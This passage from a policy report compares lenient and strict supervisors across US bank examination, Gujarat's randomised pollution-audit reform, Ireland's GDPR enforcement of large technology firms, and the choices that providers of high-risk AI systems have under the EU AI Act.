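The gap between federal and state examiners could mean that federal examiners were too harsh, so Agarwal and colleagues compared it with what happened to banks afterwards. The gap was wider in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of the government's crisis aid, and where the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at larger discounts. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's bank failure rate was associated with a gap about 40% wider.

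They found a similar pattern for individual banks. A bank was more likely to become a "problem bank" (one rated 4 or 5) if federal examiners had rated it more harshly than state examiners in the past. A one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap between their ratings raised that likelihood by 40%, even after controlling for the bank's earlier ratings and for how much the two examiners disagreed in either direction.

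These links to later trouble are weaker evidence than the gap in ratings. The rotation decided which examiner visited a bank, but nothing comparable decided which states had lenient examiners. High unemployment can make banks fail and can also make state examiners reluctant to mark them down, so leniency and failure could rise together even if leniency caused no failures. The bank-level result has another weakness. A "problem" rating is itself an examiner's judgement, so a federal examiner who distrusted a bank could have produced both the earlier gap and the later rating.

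Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a causal reading requires extra assumptions, and that the ideal number of problem banks is not zero. In the abstract of the 2013 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators*, they wrote that inconsistent supervision "adversely impacts" regulation. They changed this to "may adversely impact" in the published abstract.

The start of the rotation provides a separate test. Before it, state and federal examiners both oversaw the same banks in every period. Afterwards, a bank faced the stricter examiner only half the time. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar national banks and savings banks, whose supervision had not changed, for eight quarters before and after. The banks in the rotation received better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. They also had lower expenses, as Congress had wanted. Oversight can therefore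 weaken even if no bank moves, when a lenient supervisor's visits replace some of a strict one's.

### Why state examiners were softer

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations: concern for the local economy, lack of resources, and corruption. The first had the largest effect. A one-standard-deviation rise in state unemployment widened the gap between state and federal ratings by about 50%, and an equivalent slowdown in house prices widened it by about 20%. State examiners may hesitate to mark down a weak bank because doing so could reduce jobs and lending in their state, a concern that federal examiners share less because they are less attached to any one place. State examiners were therefore most lenient in bad times, when strict supervision was probably most important.

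Resources mattered too, though less. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, gave banks ratings closer to those of federal examiners. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation for leniency. Convictions of officials, rankings of state integrity and similar measures did not predict it. They also found no support for a "revolving door", in which examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them, because fewer examiners moved to private finance in the lenient states than in the strict ones. The researchers traced these moves through online CVs and also took them as a sign that a state had capable examiners. Because the same measure tested both skill and capture, the two effects could partly have cancelled out if both were present.

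Fees are harder to rule out as a cause of state leniency. State banking departments charge banks for supervision in proportion to bank size, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge for examinations. State leniency was about 30% greater for banks one standard deviation larger. This might reflect the fees, but large banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand.

Examiners may sometimes disagree because they know different things about a bank, not because some are more lenient. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Supervision as Information Production*, built a model that predicted ratings from public data with 70% to 80% accuracy. Actual ratings stayed closer to the predictions when examiners had less access to private information, for example because they worked far from the bank. This suggests that examiners who depart from the predictions may be using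 private information. Local knowledge could explain part of the state examiners' optimism, but it does not easily explain why the gap widened when the local economy weakened.

### Banks that changed supervisor

The rotation shows that supervisors differed. Evidence on whether banks exploited such differences comes from banks that changed charter. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, studied examinations between 1993 and 2012 of banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets. Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at their next examination, compared with about two-thirds of those that moved to a state charter. Among state banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating, compared with about half of those that switched.

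Ratings improved for switches in both directions, so softer state supervision cannot be the whole explanation. New supervisors may have been generous to arriving banks, which often brought them fees. But supervisors are also supposed to turn away troubled banks, so the banks that switched may have been safer than the rest. To separate these explanations, Rezende used differences in supervisory fees, which push some banks to switch for reasons unrelated to their health. On this estimate, switching raised a bank's chance of a rating of 1 or 2 to almost 100%. The calculation applied the states' 2013 fee schedules to all earlier years, which introduces some error. Banks that had switched also failed more often than other banks with the same rating.

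Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, took a more favourable view of switching after studying 2,298 changes of federal regulator between 1977 and 2003. A third of them followed mergers, when the combined bank often had to pick one of two regulators anyway. Managers said they made other switches to lower compliance costs, expand across the country more easily or gain powers that their previous regulator did not allow. Chase Manhattan, for instance, changed its Delaware bank's regulator in 1990 so that the bank could sell insurance. Excluding mergers, Rosen found that profits relative to assets rose by about a tenth within five years of a switch. Banks also held less capital, but their risk of failure did not rise.

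Rosen's and Rezende's results on failure can both be true. Suppose that 1% of banks rated 2 fail and 5% of banks rated 3 do (invented figures). If a bank rated 3 switches supervisors, gets a 2 and changes nothing else, its risk of failure is still 5%. That is no higher than before, as Rosen found, but five times as high as that of other banks rated 2, as Rezende's result implies. Rosen's data end before the financial crisis, and the profit gains appeared only after 1991, when bank failures were falling. Risks that banks took on in those years might not have shown up until later.

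Three failed banks show what could happen when a bank switched supervisors. Colonial Bank moved to a state charter in 2008 while the OCC was preparing to downgrade it, and failed in 2009. The OCC believed that its findings had prompted the move. Silverton Bank moved from a state charter to the OCC in 2007, and 17 months passed between its last full examination by the Federal Reserve and its first by the OCC, though the rules allowed at most 12. The OCC then cut its rating from 2 to 5. Vineyard Bank's new supervisor, the OCC, seems to have been ill-informed rather than deliberately lenient. An OCC official explained that the agency had not known about steps the previous supervisors had taken to deal with the bank's problems.

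Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, made the best-known move when it converted from a national bank into a thrift, a savings bank that specialises in home loans. This put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). According to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*, the company expected to grow more easily with "a single primary regulator". The new charter took effect on 12 March 2007. Its chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, said the change would align supervision with the company's "strategic objectives", according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*.

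Others thought Countrywide wanted a more lenient regulator. HousingWire relayed a press report that the OTS was an easier supervisor and required smaller capital reserves. Agarwal and colleagues cite the official inquiry into the financial crisis, which found that the OCC had begun to examine Countrywide's property appraisals more closely and that the Federal Reserve disliked its option adjustable-rate mortgages, which let borrowers pay less than the interest due. The company's own explanation may still be true, since a single regulator is simpler. But Countrywide had already made many of its risky loans under the OCC and the Federal Reserve, so the switch can explain only part of the damage.

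Supervisors had a financial incentive to keep large banks from leaving. Rosen reports that the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget when Chase Manhattan took a state charter in 1995. When Chase's successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue. The Center for Responsible Lending, a campaign group, argued in *Neglect and Inaction* that the OTS and the OCC had come to see banks as customers and avoided actions that might drive them away.

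In 2010, Congress abolished the OTS and restricted switching through the Dodd-Frank Act. According to the regulators' explanation, reprinted in RegAlert's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks*, a bank generally may not change charter while it is under a formal enforcement order, or a memorandum of understanding with its supervisor, over a significant problem. Under 2009 guidance, regulators were already supposed to keep a bank's existing rating in place after a switch. The ban on switching is stronger than European device makers' duty to disclose earlier refusals, because it stops the move. But it applies only once the supervisor has acted, so a bank that sees trouble coming can still leave first, as Colonial may have done.

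### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Bank examiners are public officials, whereas a private certifier depends for its income on the firm it checks. The fake hip investigation could not measure how much this changes a certifier's decisions, but an experiment in Gujarat measured the effect of changing who picks and pays pollution auditors.

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly report from a certified environmental auditor. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor. Safeguards included a limit of three consecutive years with one client and the threat of losing certification for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about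 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably invented some of their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of a different system, starting in 2009. Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they placed 233 at random in the reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

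- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

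The repeat measurements, which the researchers also made at some plants in the old system, exposed the false reports. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat measurements put 59% of plants above it. The auditors' figures clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the legal limit:

| Particle readings just under the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
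|---|---|---|
| Plants in the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut such false reports by 80%, to about 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system. The improvement thus came largely from the incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

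### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again, including at plants that had not submitted reports. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution (0.30), and the reduction in air pollution (0.05) was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11, although they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

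Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain why. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report, and better auditing reduced pollution only where the regulator was willing to act on the results.

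The experiment cannot show which part of the reform had the largest effect, because every plant in the reformed system received the whole package. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution in the reformed system jumped when the bonus began, even though the plants were gradually becoming cleaner, which is consistent with more honest reporting. Duflo and colleagues also explain why the parts would probably work poorly alone. If plants still chose their own auditors, auditors known for leniency would keep attracting clients despite the repeat visits. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason not to measure. Without checks, auditors could keep the higher pay and still not measure properly.

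They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They call these numbers tentative, and the cost of cutting pollution includes only equipment. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them.

### Applying the results to other fields

European reformers could have borrowed more from Gujarat, because device makers still choose and pay their notified bodies. Illinois lawmakers face a similar question about who should choose AI developers' auditors.

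Random assignment works best when checkers are interchangeable. Any certified team could measure a textile plant's wastewater, but a certifier that specialises in hip implants may know little about heart valves. Regulators could still assign certifiers at random within each speciality that has enough of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

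Repeat measurement is harder to copy in other fields. In Gujarat, a second team could test the same chimney a few days later with the same instruments, and the result was hard to dispute. A hip implant's dangers may take ten years to appear, so a quick second check could not show whether the certifier was right. Two certifiers could also reach the same verdict on one file and both be wrong.

Gujarat also had one regulator, which could impose the new system on every plant in the trial. In Europe, a maker could escape one state's scheme by applying in another, so central assignment would have to cover the whole market.

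The banking result may transfer more readily to AI, because it does not depend on a particular product or measuring instrument. National authorities that supervise certifiers also answer to governments that care about local jobs and firms. Agarwal and colleagues warned that a European banking system shared between national and central supervisors could have the same problem as the American one, and recommended giving the more distant supervisor the power to step in, especially in bad times and with large banks. Their results do not show how much more local jobs would influence supervisors if firms could threaten to leave, because banks could avoid their turn with the federal examiner only by changing charter.

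## Data protection: Ireland as lead regulator of large technology firms

A technology company in Europe chooses its lead privacy regulator when it chooses its headquarters, much as an American bank chooses its supervisor when it chooses its charter. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, puts the regulator in a firm's home country in charge of cross-border cases. Many of the largest firms have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which had 295 staff at the end of 2025, leads supervision of services that people use across Europe.

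### How the one-stop shop works

Without the GDPR's one-stop shop procedure, a company could face 30 investigations over a single privacy policy, one in each country of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

A company's lead authority is the data protection authority of the EU state where it has its "main establishment". This is normally its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and has the power to carry those decisions out, that office counts instead. A company with no main establishment in the EU answers to each national authority separately.

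The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities whose residents the case affects. If none of them objects within four weeks, the draft binds them all. If the lead authority rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which consists of the heads of the national authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor. The Board has one month, or two in complex cases, to decide by a two-thirds majority, after which a simple majority is enough. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

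A case against WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, went through all these steps (Court of Justice of the European Union, *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*, 2026). In December 2018 the DPC began to investigate whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data. It sent out a draft decision 24 months later, but the authorities could not agree on it, and the Board ruled in July 2021. In August, eight months after the draft, the DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million.

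Choosing a headquarters gives a technology firm less influence over its regulator than choosing a notified body gives a device maker. The device maker pays its notified body and can replace it by signing a new contract, but a technology firm has to move real decision-making to another country to change its lead authority. The DPC is funded by the state and keeps none of the fines it imposes. Other authorities can also object to each of its draft decisions, whereas most device certificates get no outside review. If a lead authority is lenient, however, the others have limited options. They can take temporary measures at home and ask the Board for an urgent ruling, as Norway did against Meta in 2023, but they generally cannot fine the company themselves.

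### Fines and waiting times

Nobody appears to publish an official count of the large firms under each authority. Ireland's cases show that it is the lead regulator for Meta, Google, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and the owner of Tinder. Luxembourg is the lead regulator for Amazon, which has its European headquarters there.

In the first three years after the GDPR took effect, Ireland's only fine on a large technology company was one of €450,000 for Twitter. By 20 April 2026 its fines totalled €4.04 billion, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, and about 70% of that was against Meta. The commission then fined Google €403 million in September 2026 and Tinder's owner €11 million in November.

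The table shows how long eight example cases took. Some are counted from a complaint or a reported breach. Three starting dates come from the DPC's inquiry numbers, which seem to record the year and month each inquiry opened.

| Case | Start | Decision | Time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users' data posted online | April 2021 | November 2022 | 1 year 7 months | €265m |
| WhatsApp's privacy information | December 2018 | August 2021 | 2 years 8 months | €225m |
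| Facebook's data transfers to the US | August 2020 | May 2023 | 2 years 9 months | €1,200m |
| TikTok's data transfers to China | September 2021 | April 2025 | 3 years 7 months | €530m |
| Personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram | May 2018 | December 2022 | 4 years 7 months | €390m |
| Facebook data breach | September 2018 | December 2024 | 6 years 3 months | €251m |
| Google's location data | February 2020 | September 2026 | 6 years 7 months | €403m |
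| Tinder users' access to their data | January 2020 | November 2026 | 6 years 10 months | €11m |

The slowest case in the table ended in the smallest fine, so a large fine does not necessarily mean that a case was difficult. The slowest case concerned a tool that gave Tinder users an incomplete copy of their data (European Data Protection Board, *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million*, 2026).

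### When the Board overruled Ireland

The clearest evidence that Ireland was more lenient than its peers is in its draft decisions, because the other authorities judged the same facts under the same law. In the WhatsApp case, Ireland's Data Protection Commission proposed a fine of €50 million. Eight authorities disputed the draft, and the European Data Protection Board told Ireland to raise the fine, according to ITPro's *WhatsApp fined €225 million over obscure data sharing policies*. The final fine was €225 million, four and a half times the proposed amount.

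In the advertising cases, Meta argued that personalised advertising was part of its contract with users, so it did not need their consent. According to Echo Live's *Facebook parent company fined €390m by Data Protection Commissioner*, the DPC agreed that the GDPR did not rule this out, and ten of 47 authorities objected. (There are more authorities than countries because Germany's states have their own.) The Board upheld the DPC's finding that Meta had been unclear with its users, but rejected the contract argument and added a further breach. Irish Legal News' *Facebook and Instagram fined €390m over GDPR breaches* reports that the DPC had proposed fines of €36 million for Facebook and €23 million for Instagram. The final fines were €210 million and €180 million, almost six and almost eight times as much.

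The Board applied the same reasoning to WhatsApp, which led to a further €5.5 million fine in January 2023, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission fines WhatsApp additional €5.5m over GDPR breach* (2023). The €1.2 billion fine for Facebook's transfers to the United States also followed a binding decision. All seven binding decisions that the Board adopted between July 2022 and October 2023 concerned companies for which Ireland was the lead regulator, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Bindende besluiten*. Six settled disputes over Irish drafts, and the seventh responded to an urgent request from Norway. Fines that went through the Board make up about €2.6 billion of the €4.04 billion.

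A disagreement over law doesn't prove that Ireland was trying to protect Meta. Thirty-seven of the 47 authorities did not object to Ireland's reading of the contract rule, although some may have left the argument to others. The proposed fines are stronger evidence of leniency, because Ireland's peers wanted higher fines even for the breaches everyone agreed on.

The Board adopted no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, although the number of one-stop-shop procedures rose from 982 to 1,299. The Board sees this as a sign of growing consensus. Ireland fined large technology companies about €1.18 billion in those two years without a dispute, so it may have learned to propose decisions its peers would accept. Other authorities may also have become less willing to start disputes that add months to a case.

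### Whether firms went to Ireland for a lenient regulator

Critics often present the Irish record as forum shopping. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026), an opinion article about the AI Act, claims that companies choose among national regulators on tax grounds, and that Ireland's wish to remain attractive for tax purposes conflicts with its duty to fine the same companies. The article offers no evidence about why any particular firm chose Ireland.

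The timing is evidence against the simple claim that large technology firms chose Ireland for weak data protection enforcement. Google opened its Dublin office in 2003 and Facebook followed in 2008, before anyone could have known how Ireland would enforce the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. Low corporate tax, an English-speaking workforce and other American firms already in the country are enough to explain the choice. Facebook's decision in 2018 to move its non-European users away from its Irish company also suggests that it expected Irish supervision to be a burden.

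However, Ireland's reputation as a regulator is older than the GDPR. When Meta was fined €1.2 billion in 2023, the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems said the fine had taken "10 years of litigation against the Irish DPC", according to 24 News HD's *Meta hit with record 1.2-billion-euro fine over EU data rules*. Companies that had come for the low taxes could therefore have found that the regulator was slow and had another reason to stay, much as PIP kept a certifier whose visits it could predict. TikTok made its Irish company responsible for European users' data in 2020, when the one-stop shop was already working, but by then Dublin also had Europe's largest pool of staff who knew how to run such a business.

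A company can change its regulator without moving its users or products, as Google did. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million because Android users could not easily find out how it used their location and targeted advertising at them, according to the marketing trade body DMA's *Google fined €50 million under GDPR*. France could decide the case because Google had no main establishment in the EU at the time. Its large Dublin office did not make the decisions about the data in question. Google then gave its Irish company that responsibility, and by February 2020 the DPC was acting as its lead authority.

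The French decision came eight months after the GDPR took effect, while Ireland took more than six years over its own case about Google and location data. The Irish inquiry covered three features and more breaches, and ended in a fine eight times as large. France also did not have to consult other regulators, but the WhatsApp case suggests that consultation accounts for only months of the difference.

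### Ireland's defence

The DPC points to the volume of its work. By the end of 2024 it had concluded 82% of the cross-border complaints it had received as lead authority since 2018, according to *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 annual report* (2025). Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records another 208 complaints concluded in 2025, 43% more than in 2024, and more than 1,000 requests for assistance from other authorities. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* puts Irish fines at nearly €531 million of the €1.1 billion that European authorities imposed that year.

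The number of concluded complaints is a poor measure of strictness because it includes those settled or dismissed. In 2025 the DPC reported 163 amicable resolutions through the cooperation procedure and dismissed or rejected 34 cross-border cases. A settlement may satisfy the complainant without changing how the company treats everyone else. The value of fines is also a poor measure, because Ireland supervises the companies with the highest turnover and the maximum fine depends on turnover.

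The most damaging figure for Ireland is the small share of its fines that it has collected. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported in September that Ireland had collected only €20 million of about €4.5 billion. Under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal suspends collection. In April 2026, eleven fines on technology companies, worth €4.02 billion, were awaiting appeals. The DPC had collected only two fines from technology companies, €17 million from Meta and €450,000 from Twitter. The other 19 fines it had collected, totaling about €2.6 million, came mainly from Irish public bodies, banks and charities.

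The DPC is not to blame for appeals. The GDPR sets the maximum fine across Europe but leaves court procedure and collection to each state, so companies under the same rule may have to pay much sooner in one country than in another.

Appeals may now take longer. In February 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that WhatsApp could challenge the Board's decision directly in the EU courts, as well as contesting the Irish fine in Ireland. It sent the case back to a lower court, which had not yet considered whether WhatsApp broke the rules. An EU judgment would at least settle the question for every authority. Orders to change a practice can also be delayed. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reported in June that Ireland was reconsidering its order against TikTok, a year after issuing it.

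### New deadlines

The EU has responded to the delays with a procedural regulation, which entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027. According to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, differences between national procedures had hindered the one-stop shop. All authorities will use the same criteria to decide whether to accept a complaint, and both sides will have a right to be heard.

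The regulation also sets time limits. According to Eubelius' *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way*, the political agreement behind it gives an authority 15 months to finish an investigation, 27 in complex cases, and 12 where simple cooperation is enough. Seven of the eight cases in the table took longer than 27 months from start to finish, although the draft in the WhatsApp case was ready after 24. The limits do not shorten appeals, and an authority could meet them by investigating less.

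### Supervising AI without a decision

The one-stop shop also covers AI products that use personal data, although the AI Act has no equivalent. Ireland opened an inquiry in September 2024 into whether Google had assessed the privacy risks of PaLM 2 before developing the model, and another in April 2025 into X's use of Europeans' data to train AI. Neither had led to a fine by April 2026.

Informal pressure has worked faster. In November 2026, X stopped training AI on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, after a request from the Irish regulator (EconoTimes, *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, 2026). On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that users' AI agents could read, but had promised not to after a few weeks of talks (*DPC statement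 on AI agents*, 2026). These promises would protect, among others, people who write to someone with an AI agent without knowing that software is reading their messages.

If the companies keep their promises, this protected people better than a fine six years later would have. But the DPC did not name the companies or publish the terms. It also issued no draft decision, so other authorities had nothing to formally object to. They have to trust a lead authority's judgement more when it relies more on private talks.

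### What the Board corrected and what delay cost

The European Data Protection Board's powers begin when a lead authority submits a draft decision. The Board can raise a fine, add a breach or reject a legal argument, and it did all three to Irish drafts. Its dispute procedure does not cover a lead authority's choice of which companies to investigate, how broadly, or how quickly. An authority that wanted to protect a company would therefore do better to work slowly than to propose a small fine.

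Delay also makes a fine cheaper. Meta's €390 million fine for personalised advertising, spread over the four years and seven months that the case took, comes to about €85 million a year. That is less than a third of the €296 million Meta took in on an average day in 2021. The order to change its advertising could cost Meta much more than the fine, but it came only at the end of the case.

A late decision can do almost nothing for users. The Google case concerned practices between May 2018 and February 2020, which Google said it had changed long ago, according to Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026). The DPC found that people could have been unaware that Google was using their location to influence them with advertising. Their loss of privacy cannot be undone, and no court or authority has put a figure on the harm.

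## High-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act: what a provider can choose

The AI Act sets the same requirements for high-risk AI systems in all 27 member states, but it divides the checking among national authorities, private certifiers and the companies themselves. A provider (the Act's word for whoever develops an AI system and sells it under its own name) can therefore influence who checks its product and sometimes whether anyone does.

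Suppose a company in Porto sells face-recognition software to sports stadiums. The software compares every spectator filmed at the gates with a list of banned fans and alerts a steward when it finds a match. The company has 80 employees and annual sales of €20 million, and it wants customers in Portugal, Greece, Ireland, Finland and Lithuania. This example ignores data protection law, which might forbid such a system in some of these countries.

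### Choosing when to launch

The Act defines high-risk systems in two ways. Annex III lists eight areas of use, including biometrics, education and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. A system also counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that existing EU law requires an outside body to certify. AI for robot-assisted surgery is one example. Providers of either kind of system must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure.

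Picking faces out of a crowd is on the Annex III list, but none of these requirements applies yet. Lawmakers had planned to apply them to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products a year later. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and states' slowness in setting up authorities. The standards organisations had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a note last updated in October 2026. The delay applies throughout the EU, so people in countries that had prepared on time also lost 16 months of protection.

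The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, until their design changes significantly. Under the 2026 amendments, a single sale secures the exemption. If the Porto company lawfully sells its software to one stadium in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to other stadiums without certification. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but that deadline would not apply to privately run stadiums.

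Launching a system before the rules apply is arbitrage between dates, and it works equally well in every member state. The exemption lasts until a significant update, so it will probably end sooner for software than for a hip implant, because developers keep updating software. But the provider makes the first judgement about whether an update is significant, and a company that wants to stay exempt has a reason to delay a major improvement, even one that would make the system safer.

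### Judging one's own system

A provider also decides for itself whether its system is high-risk. Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. Software that only converts job applications to a common format could qualify, but software that profiles the applicants could not, because the Act always treats profiling in the listed areas as high-risk.

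The Porto company would struggle to use this exemption, because a match leads directly to a steward stopping somebody. It might do better to sell its product as a ticket check and leave each stadium to add a list of banned fans. The Act does not class software as high-risk if it only verifies a person's claimed identity, for example by comparing a season-ticket holder's face at the gate with the photograph on file. A stadium that added a list of banned fans would change the system's purpose, so the Act would treat the stadium as the provider, with a provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original developer would not have to help the stadium comply if it had clearly stated that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

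This is categorical arbitrage, which exploits legal labels instead of borders. Uneven enforcement still matters, because the label holds only until an authority questions it. A provider that exempts itself must write down its reasons before the sale, show them to an authority on request, and enter the system in an EU database. Lawmakers wanted registration to be simpler and more proportionate, so the 2026 amendments removed two items from these entries, the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale. A Finnish inspector who finds the Porto company's ticket check in the database can no longer tell from the entry whether anyone in Finland uses it.

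An authority that disagrees with a provider's classification can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them. Authorities may still disagree with one another about vague terms such as "narrow procedural task", and a provider benefits from a lenient reading until an authority takes up the case.

### Choosing a certifier

Most providers of high-risk AI systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so they have no certifier to choose. This applies in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education, credit and policing. Notified bodies, which are independent certifiers, mainly assess biometric systems and AI in products that already require third-party certification.

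Even a biometric provider may assess itself if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the requirements, or the substitute specifications that the Commission can adopt. By October 2026, the EU had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on providers' quality management, according to the European Parliament Research Service. The Porto company would therefore need a notified body for now. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and has estimated that a European standard takes six years on average. At that pace, the remaining ones would arrive in May 2029, about 17 months after the rules begin. The company could then assess itself without a notified body.

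Article 43 of the Act lets the provider "choose any of the notified bodies" (SpringLex, 2024), so the Porto company could apply in any member state that has one. The company loses this choice if it sells to the police or to immigration or asylum authorities, because a public supervisor then acts as the certifier.

The 2026 amendments added another exception, for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. If such a system needs outside certification, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and assigns it to a notified body. This resembles the reformed pollution audits in Gujarat, except that the AI provider pays the notified body directly instead of through a central fund.

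Where providers do choose, the AI Act has fewer protections against shopping than the Medical Device Regulation of 2017:

| Protection | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applying to two certifiers at once | Forbidden | The provider declares that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere |
| Earlier refusals | The maker declares them | The certifier informs all other certifiers |
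| Applications withdrawn before a decision | The maker declares them | No specific duty |
| Inspection before a certifier may start work | A joint team from the Commission and other states | The home authority alone |
| Unannounced visits to the provider | At least once every five years | No fixed minimum |

The AI Act's rule on refusals is stronger than the provider's declaration in one respect, because it does not depend on the provider's honesty. However, a provider that expects a refusal can withdraw its application first, leaving the certifier with no refusal to report. The provider might then argue that a slightly revised file is not "the same application", so its declaration would still be true.

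A certifier needs approval only from its home authority, though the Commission and other member states have the usual period in which to object. The Commission can later investigate a certifier it has doubts about and withdraw its designation if the home state does nothing. But no outside team visits a certifier before it starts work.

There are two partial substitutes. Since 2026 the Act has included a list of codes that limit what each certifier may assess. The Porto company's certifier would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for systems that process images and video. These requirements should exclude a body that has only examined text classifiers, for example. The amendments also let certifiers that need approval under both the AI Act and a product law submit a single application and undergo a unified assessment, where the product law provides for this.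 If device law did, the joint teams might also examine device certifiers' knowledge of AI.

There seems to be no published count of the notified bodies that states have designated under the AI Act. States that have not yet appointed an authority to designate them can't have many, and in the scheme's first years there may be too few for providers to shop around much.

### Choosing an authority

A provider cannot choose its supervisor by choosing its headquarters. The Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act has no equivalent of the one-stop shop in data protection, and each state's market surveillance authority acts on the AI systems that people sell and use in that state.

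Suppose the Porto company's software is on sale in all five countries and an Irish authority discovers that it keeps mistaking innocent Black spectators for banned fans. The case would proceed as follows:

1. The Irish authority evaluates the system. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct or withdraw the system within 15 working days at most.
2. If the company complies, it must correct the system everywhere in the EU.
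3. If it doesn't, Ireland provisionally bans or restricts the system on the Irish market and notifies the Commission and the other states.
4. If nobody objects within three months, the law treats the Irish measure as justified, and every other state must take similar action without undue delay.
5. If Portugal objects, perhaps to protect a local employer, the Commission consults both sides and decides within six months of Ireland's notification. If it upholds the Irish measure, all states must follow it. Otherwise Ireland must withdraw it.

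After the first evaluation, the process should take about four months without an objection and about seven with one, much faster than most of Ireland's privacy cases. More importantly, unlike in those cases, a strict authority can begin without waiting for a lenient one, and its own public is protected during the dispute.

An AI provider has to satisfy the authority in every country where it sells, so it cannot get by with one lax regulator the way a device maker can with one lax certifier out of 78. If each authority independently had a 10% chance per year of discovering a given fault (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, with five working authorities and 27% with three. Independence is doubtful, because authorities may wait for one another to do expensive work. On the other hand, one complaint or newspaper report may alert all of them at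 once.

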